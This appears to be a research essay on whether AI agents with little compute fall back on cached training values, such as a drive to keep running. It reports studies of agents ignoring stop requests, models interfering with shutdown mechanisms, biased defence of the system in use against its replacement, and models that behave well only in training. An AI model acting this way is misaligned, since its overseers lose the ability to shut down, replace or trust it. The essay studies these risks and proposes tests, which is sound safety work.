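Suppose an agent maintains a company's servers. In training it earned most of its reward by running until a job was finished, so it has cached values of 0.9 for staying up and 0.2 for stopping. A technician has to replace a disk in the machine the agent runs on and asks it to stop. Stopping is now worth 1 and staying up is worth 0.

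With no lookahead, the agent compares 0.9 with 0.2 and stays up. With one step of lookahead, it compares 0 with 1 and stops. Its goal is the same in both cases. Without lookahead, the agent is only using a value that was accurate in training, though to the technician it would seem to be resisting her.

Simulating one step is enough here because the reward for stopping comes at once. If the reward came only when the new disk was working, two steps later, an agent that uses plan-until-habit and simulates one step would compare the cached value of still running (0.9) with that of having stopped (0.2), and would keep running. With many requests to stop, the benefit likewise comes after the agent has stopped.

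With a different training history, the cache would favor stopping. An agent that pays a small cost for every step it runs, and has nothing left to earn, learns that stopping is better. It also matters how often the agent received requests to stop. Suppose it stores a single value for each action, whatever the situation, and a share f of its training episodes contained such a request. The stored values are then averages:

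staying up = 0.9 × (1 − f)

stopping = 0.2 × (1 − f) + 1 × f

Stopping has the higher value once f is above about 41%, which would take a lot of requests. An agent that stores separate values for situations with a request needs very few. Suppose it starts with the general values of 0.9 for staying up and 0.2 for stopping, has a learning rate of 0.5, and earns nothing when it ignores a request. Ignoring three requests lowers the value of staying up to 0.45, then 0.23, then 0.11. At the fourth request it stops, and the reward of 1 raises the value of stopping to 0.6. After that, it chooses correctly from its cached values even if its lookahead is cut.

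So when this agent is short of compute, it acts on whatever it stored in training. Whether that is a drive to keep running depends on what it experienced in training.

### Collecting keys and shields for no reason

The best evidence that training can store the value of a means comes from video games. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes a maze game in which an agent collects keys and uses them to open chests, and only opening a chest earns a reward. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so nearly every key was useful. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, though the extra keys gained it nothing and collecting them delayed its reward.

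*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) explains why training may not correct an agent that values a means for its own sake. In a maze with 3 keys and 10 chests, an agent that values keys for their own sake behaves almost like one that values only chests. In a maze with 10 keys and 3 chests, it makes long detours for keys it can't use. Training only on mazes of the first type therefore barely penalizes the agent for valuing keys.

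*Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) gives an example closer to self-protection. An agent gained a point for each apple it collected and lost one whenever a monster caught it. It could also pick up shields, which protected it from monsters but never earned points. One agent trained in 25-step episodes, in which monsters were almost always present. In 200-step tests, it often destroyed all the monsters and then went on collecting shields instead of apples. Agents trained in 100-step episodes had experienced stretches without monsters, and once the monsters were gone they picked up shields about as often as an agent moving at random.

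The remedy matches the constructed example, in which a few requests to stop were enough to correct the cache. Even a little variety in training can help a lot. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents on a game in which a coin was always at the right-hand end. The agents learned to head right and ignored the coin when it was elsewhere. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this error.

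These experiments support only the premise about storage. Langosco and colleagues' agents chose each move with a single pass through a network, so there was no search to cut short, and whatever made them collect useless keys was active all the time.

The experiments also don't show what form the stored tendency takes. In the coin game, one component of the agent estimated how good its situation was, and another chose its moves. The first had learned to value a particular location, and the second had learned to move right. So a stored value and a stored response can differ within one agent, as cached values and habits can in people.

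### When a means becomes an end

A cached value is an estimate, and an agent can correct it by planning. A drive would be much harder to correct after terminalization, the process by which something first valued as a means comes to be valued for itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) calls this intrinsification and describes it as a way an AI system's goals can drift unpredictably. It notes that such drift is possible if agents keep adapting to their environment instead of staying essentially fixed after training. A deployed model whose parameters never change would have to acquire the new goal during training or through some lasting memory.

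Training might produce agents that want certain means for their own sake because this saves computation. An agent that wants only the final result has to work out each time which means lead to it, while one that wants the means themselves can skip that step and spend its effort on getting them. Langosco and colleagues compare this to evolution, which selected for reproduction but left people caring about food and love. They also cite work by Singh and colleagues showing that agents with limited experience or computation often earn more true reward if they train on a proxy, a substitute goal that usually goes along with the real one. An agent that trains with little compute may therefore be better off storing means as ends, at least until its circumstances change.

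Some AI safety researchers add that strategies adopted early can become entrenched because later strategies depend on them. It is unclear how common this is. Many people work at a job for decades and still value it only for the pay.

A goal comes with limits as long as it stays a means. If the server agent wants more memory only to finish a job, it has reason to stop once it has enough and to leave alone the memory that another part of the same project needs. An agent that wants memory as an end in itself has no such reason to stop, so some researchers regard instrumental goals as friendlier than terminal ones. An agent acting on a cached value also ignores the limits, but only until it has time to look ahead.

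### How little confusion it takes

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) shows how badly an agent can do when its reward function mixes means with ends. In the paper's example, an agent moves between three states. It earns nothing in the waiting state, from which it can reach an intermediate state. Each step in the intermediate state gives a reward of −1, but from there the agent can reach the goal, which brings a large reward and sends it back to waiting. The agent can also stay in the intermediate state forever, which is the worst possible policy.

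Suppose the goal is worth 20 and an agent that is waiting and trying to move on succeeds once in 100 steps on average. A full round takes 102 steps and earns 19, or about 0.19 a step. Compared with waiting, being in the intermediate state has a long-run value of 18.6, and being at the goal has a value of 19.8. These values are close because the goal is one step from the intermediate state.

Suppose the designers' reward function is slightly wrong, so that each state's reward is mostly its true reward but partly its long-run value.

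| Share of long-run value in the reward | Reward per step for remaining in the intermediate state | Average reward for continuing to the goal | What the agent does | True average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | −1.00 | 0.19 | Continues | 0.19 |
| 5% | −0.02 | 0.20 | Continues | 0.19 |
| 7% | 0.37 | 0.20 | Remains | −1.00 |
| 10% | 0.96 | 0.21 | Remains | −1.00 |

At 5% the mistake has no effect on behavior. At 7% the agent remains in the intermediate state and gets the worst possible result.

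Such a mixture can easily arise when a system learns what people want from their choices. Marklund and colleagues imagine Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may like vegetables, or she may dislike them but want to be healthy. A common method of learning rewards from choices assumes that people judge only what they get at each step. If people also consider where each step leads, the method can learn a state's long-run value as though it were the reward. In one setting Marklund and colleagues analyze, the learned reward equals the long-run value apart from a constant.

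They describe an agent that Ibarz and colleagues trained this way on the game Montezuma's Revenge. It had to climb a ladder to fetch a key, which would complete the level and end its chance of further reward. Instead, it stayed on the top rung indefinitely.

The same mechanism could turn people's wish for an agent to stop into a drive to keep running. Suppose the people in charge want the agent to shut down, and the reward function it learns from them also rewards steps toward shutting down. The agent may then keep taking those steps without ever finishing, because shutting down would end the rewards.

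Marklund and colleagues prove the severe result only for their three-state example, which relies on a goal that the agent can't revisit often and an intermediate state where it can stay as long as it likes. They also expect their exact definition of the mixture to be too strict for real systems. The example doesn't depend on a shortage of compute, because the agent plans perfectly for the reward it was given. More compute would correct the server agent's outdated estimate, but it would only make an agent with a terminalized drive better at pursuing that drive.

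### Which savings leave the store intact?

When a shortage of compute shortens an agent's search or chain of reasoning, it weakens planning more than what the agent has already learned. A tree search with a smaller budget runs fewer simulations but uses the same prior, and a language model with reasoning switched off still uses the same parameters. The evidence for this difference is therefore stronger for machines than for people, because a second task that fills people's working memory also makes them learn more slowly and choose more erratically.

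But companies also save compute in other ways. They may send some requests to a smaller model, which has a different store of cached values, or compress the model, which changed how Llama-3.1-8B answered questions about its replacement. So predicting how an agent short of compute will behave requires knowing what has been cut.

Penalizing a model during training for computing too long may make it less likely to learn to plan at all. But if it does learn to plan, the penalty favors ready-made proxies, since they take less time than working out what serves the real goal. Time limits in training could therefore teach the model the proxies it falls back on when it is short of compute after training.

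Another hope was that time penalties could make models safer. A model that behaves well only during training has to spend time checking whether training is over, so selecting for speed should favor a model that always behaves well. *Are minimal circuits deceptive?*, a post from research at OpenAI, argues that this isn't guaranteed. If tasks vary enough, the fastest program may be one that learns to solve each new task on the spot. The penalty makes that learning procedure fast, but the solutions the procedure finds may not be the fastest or safest.

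A commenter objected that the fastest program might have good solutions built in and not need to learn. The post's author replied that for a large enough family of problems, looking up a stored answer could take longer than finding one. The proof assumes that the fast learning procedure would produce a deceptive model on at least one task, so it shows that the hope can fail but not how often.

### Is there a stored drive to keep running?

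The evidence for the fourth premise comes mainly from asking language models about shutdown. *Guarded Gradient-Based Activation Steering of Shutdown Responses in Qwen3.5-0.8B* (2026) summarizes questionnaire studies by Perez and colleagues, in which larger models expressed a stronger preference for keeping their goals. More training on human feedback increased the models' stated preference for avoiding shutdown. The same paper makes a small model choose between KEEP and STOP in invented scenarios, and cautions that choosing KEEP doesn't demonstrate a self-preservation objective.

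It also describes an experiment in which some models with access to tools interfered with a shutdown mechanism while trying to finish a task. The experiment tested behavior rather than questionnaire answers, but a model that disables a shutdown to finish its work may have planned to do so, rather than acted on a stored drive. Migliarini and colleagues mention a similar report by Schlatter and colleagues, and a criticism of it by Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who suggested that conflicting instructions might explain the result. That explanation doesn't involve a stored drive either.

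The replacement decisions that Migliarini and colleagues studied are more useful here, since most of the models they ran at several reasoning settings showed less bias when they reasoned more. The researchers also asked each model to judge the same upgrades from an outsider's position. The most biased models departed from the outsider's view when they answered as the system in use, but tended to agree with it when they answered as the replacement. That fits a tendency to defend the system in use better than a general habit of arguing for one's own side.

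In another version, the system in use was a known security risk that wrote malicious code or used vulnerable software more often than its replacement. This resembles a devaluation test, because keeping the system now has an obvious drawback. If a model's bias comes from a stored tendency, the drawback should have little effect on its choice when it doesn't reason.

| Model | Rate in ordinary upgrades | Rate when the old system is a security risk |
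|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (no reasoning) | 66.1% | 69.6% |
| Qwen3-30B, Instruct version (no reasoning) | 76.6% | 78.4% |
| Qwen3-8B (with reasoning) | 41.6% | 30.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b (with reasoning) | 54.7% | 36.8% |
| Qwen3-30B, Thinking version | 33.1% | 46.0% |
| gemma-3-12b | 64.2% | 47.6% |

The first four rows match what a stored tendency would produce. The Thinking version of Qwen3-30B moved in the opposite direction, though its rate also varied widely between runs in the ordinary test. The models are few and small, and they differ in many other ways, so the pattern is little more than a reason to run a proper experiment.

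### Would a hurried agent be safer?

A shortage of compute would probably make an AI agent safer by preventing elaborate schemes to gain power against the wishes of the people in charge. These usually take several steps, such as finding a way in, avoiding notice and preparing for what people will do next, and an agent with no lookahead can't manage that. But ignoring a request to stop takes a single step, as does keeping access to a system after a job is over. An agent can also write a plan when it has plenty of compute and carry it out when it has little, as Zheng and colleagues' rescue agent did with its stored list.

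An agent may also have no stored drive and instead work out in every session that staying in operation would help with its task. On this view, the risk is much the same whether or not the agent stores the drive. But a shortage of compute would make the agent less likely to act on the drive rather than more, because it would have less time to work out that survival is useful.

| Source of the drive | Effect of less compute | Effect of more compute |
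|---|---|---|
| Outdated cached value | Drive appears | Planning corrects it |
| Means that has become an end | Drive remains, pursued clumsily | Drive remains, pursued skillfully |
| Worked out anew from each task | Drive fades | Drive appears |
| None, because the trained default is to comply | Agent complies | Agent complies unless it reasons its way to a drive |

If agents rediscover their instrumental goals each time, an instruction that takes priority over the task might also control them. Migliarini and colleagues tried something similar when they told two versions of Qwen3-30B to accept replacement. The bias rate fell from 33.2% to 3.2% in the Thinking version and from 76.6% to 32.1% in the Instruct version, which answers without a reasoning stage. The bias that remained in the Instruct version could be a stored tendency that an instruction doesn't fully override, but 32.1% isn't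 far above the 25% that random answers would give.

Compliance is a plausible default for commercial models, since developers train them to follow instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.5's readiness to give way to weaker rivals may be an example. But an agent that has learned to finish what the user asked for may keep working despite a request to stop, or it may stop for anyone who asks. The questionnaire results of Perez and colleagues also suggest that training on human feedback doesn't always make models more willing to be shut down.

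Finally, a network has no cortisol or noradrenaline, so the experiments in which stress hormones changed people's choices give no reason to expect the same of a language model. The human evidence on stress is also too mixed to support an argument about machines. That argument has to rest on how machines store values and what happens when their search is cut short. The human deadline experiments add little to it, since engineers had already built plan-until-habit into programs.

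### Testing at both ends

How a drive changes with compute is expected to depend on which of the four sources it comes from, so developers should test an agent at the lowest and highest effort settings and the shortest and longest time limits it will have in use. If requests go to a smaller or compressed model during busy periods, that model needs the same tests.

Suppose the server agent keeps running whenever it fails to finish its lookahead, which happens on 1% of requests at the highest effort and 40% at the lowest. A hundred tests at the highest effort have a 63% chance of catching the fault, while five tests at the lowest have a 92% chance. If the agent instead works out the drive from its task, high-effort tests are better at catching it, and low-effort tests would miss it.

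Testers need to reduce the agent's computation, not just tell it that compute is short. They should lower the effort setting in some runs and interrupt the reasoning in others, since these had opposite effects in Li and colleagues' experiments. They should also use the same scenarios at every compute level, so that differences between scenarios aren't mistaken for effects of compute.

The scenarios should include cases where the agent is right to keep running, such as when someone without the authority to shut it down asks it to stop. Otherwise an agent that stops for everybody will get a perfect score. The scenarios should also include close decisions, because in the replacement tests the bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, and it shrank as the advantage grew. A test made up of obvious cases could miss it.

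Testers can check whether a drive is an outdated estimate by adapting the rat experiment. They would train a small agent in a setting that rewards it for staying running, then tell or show it, outside that setting, that staying running is now worthless. They would then observe it with its search switched off, and again with search restored. If it stops only when search is restored, the drive was a cached value. If it keeps running in both cases even though it can predict the result, it has probably come to value staying running for its own sake. Repeating the experiment with agents that received more or fewer requests to stop during training would show how much experience it takes to change what they fall back on.
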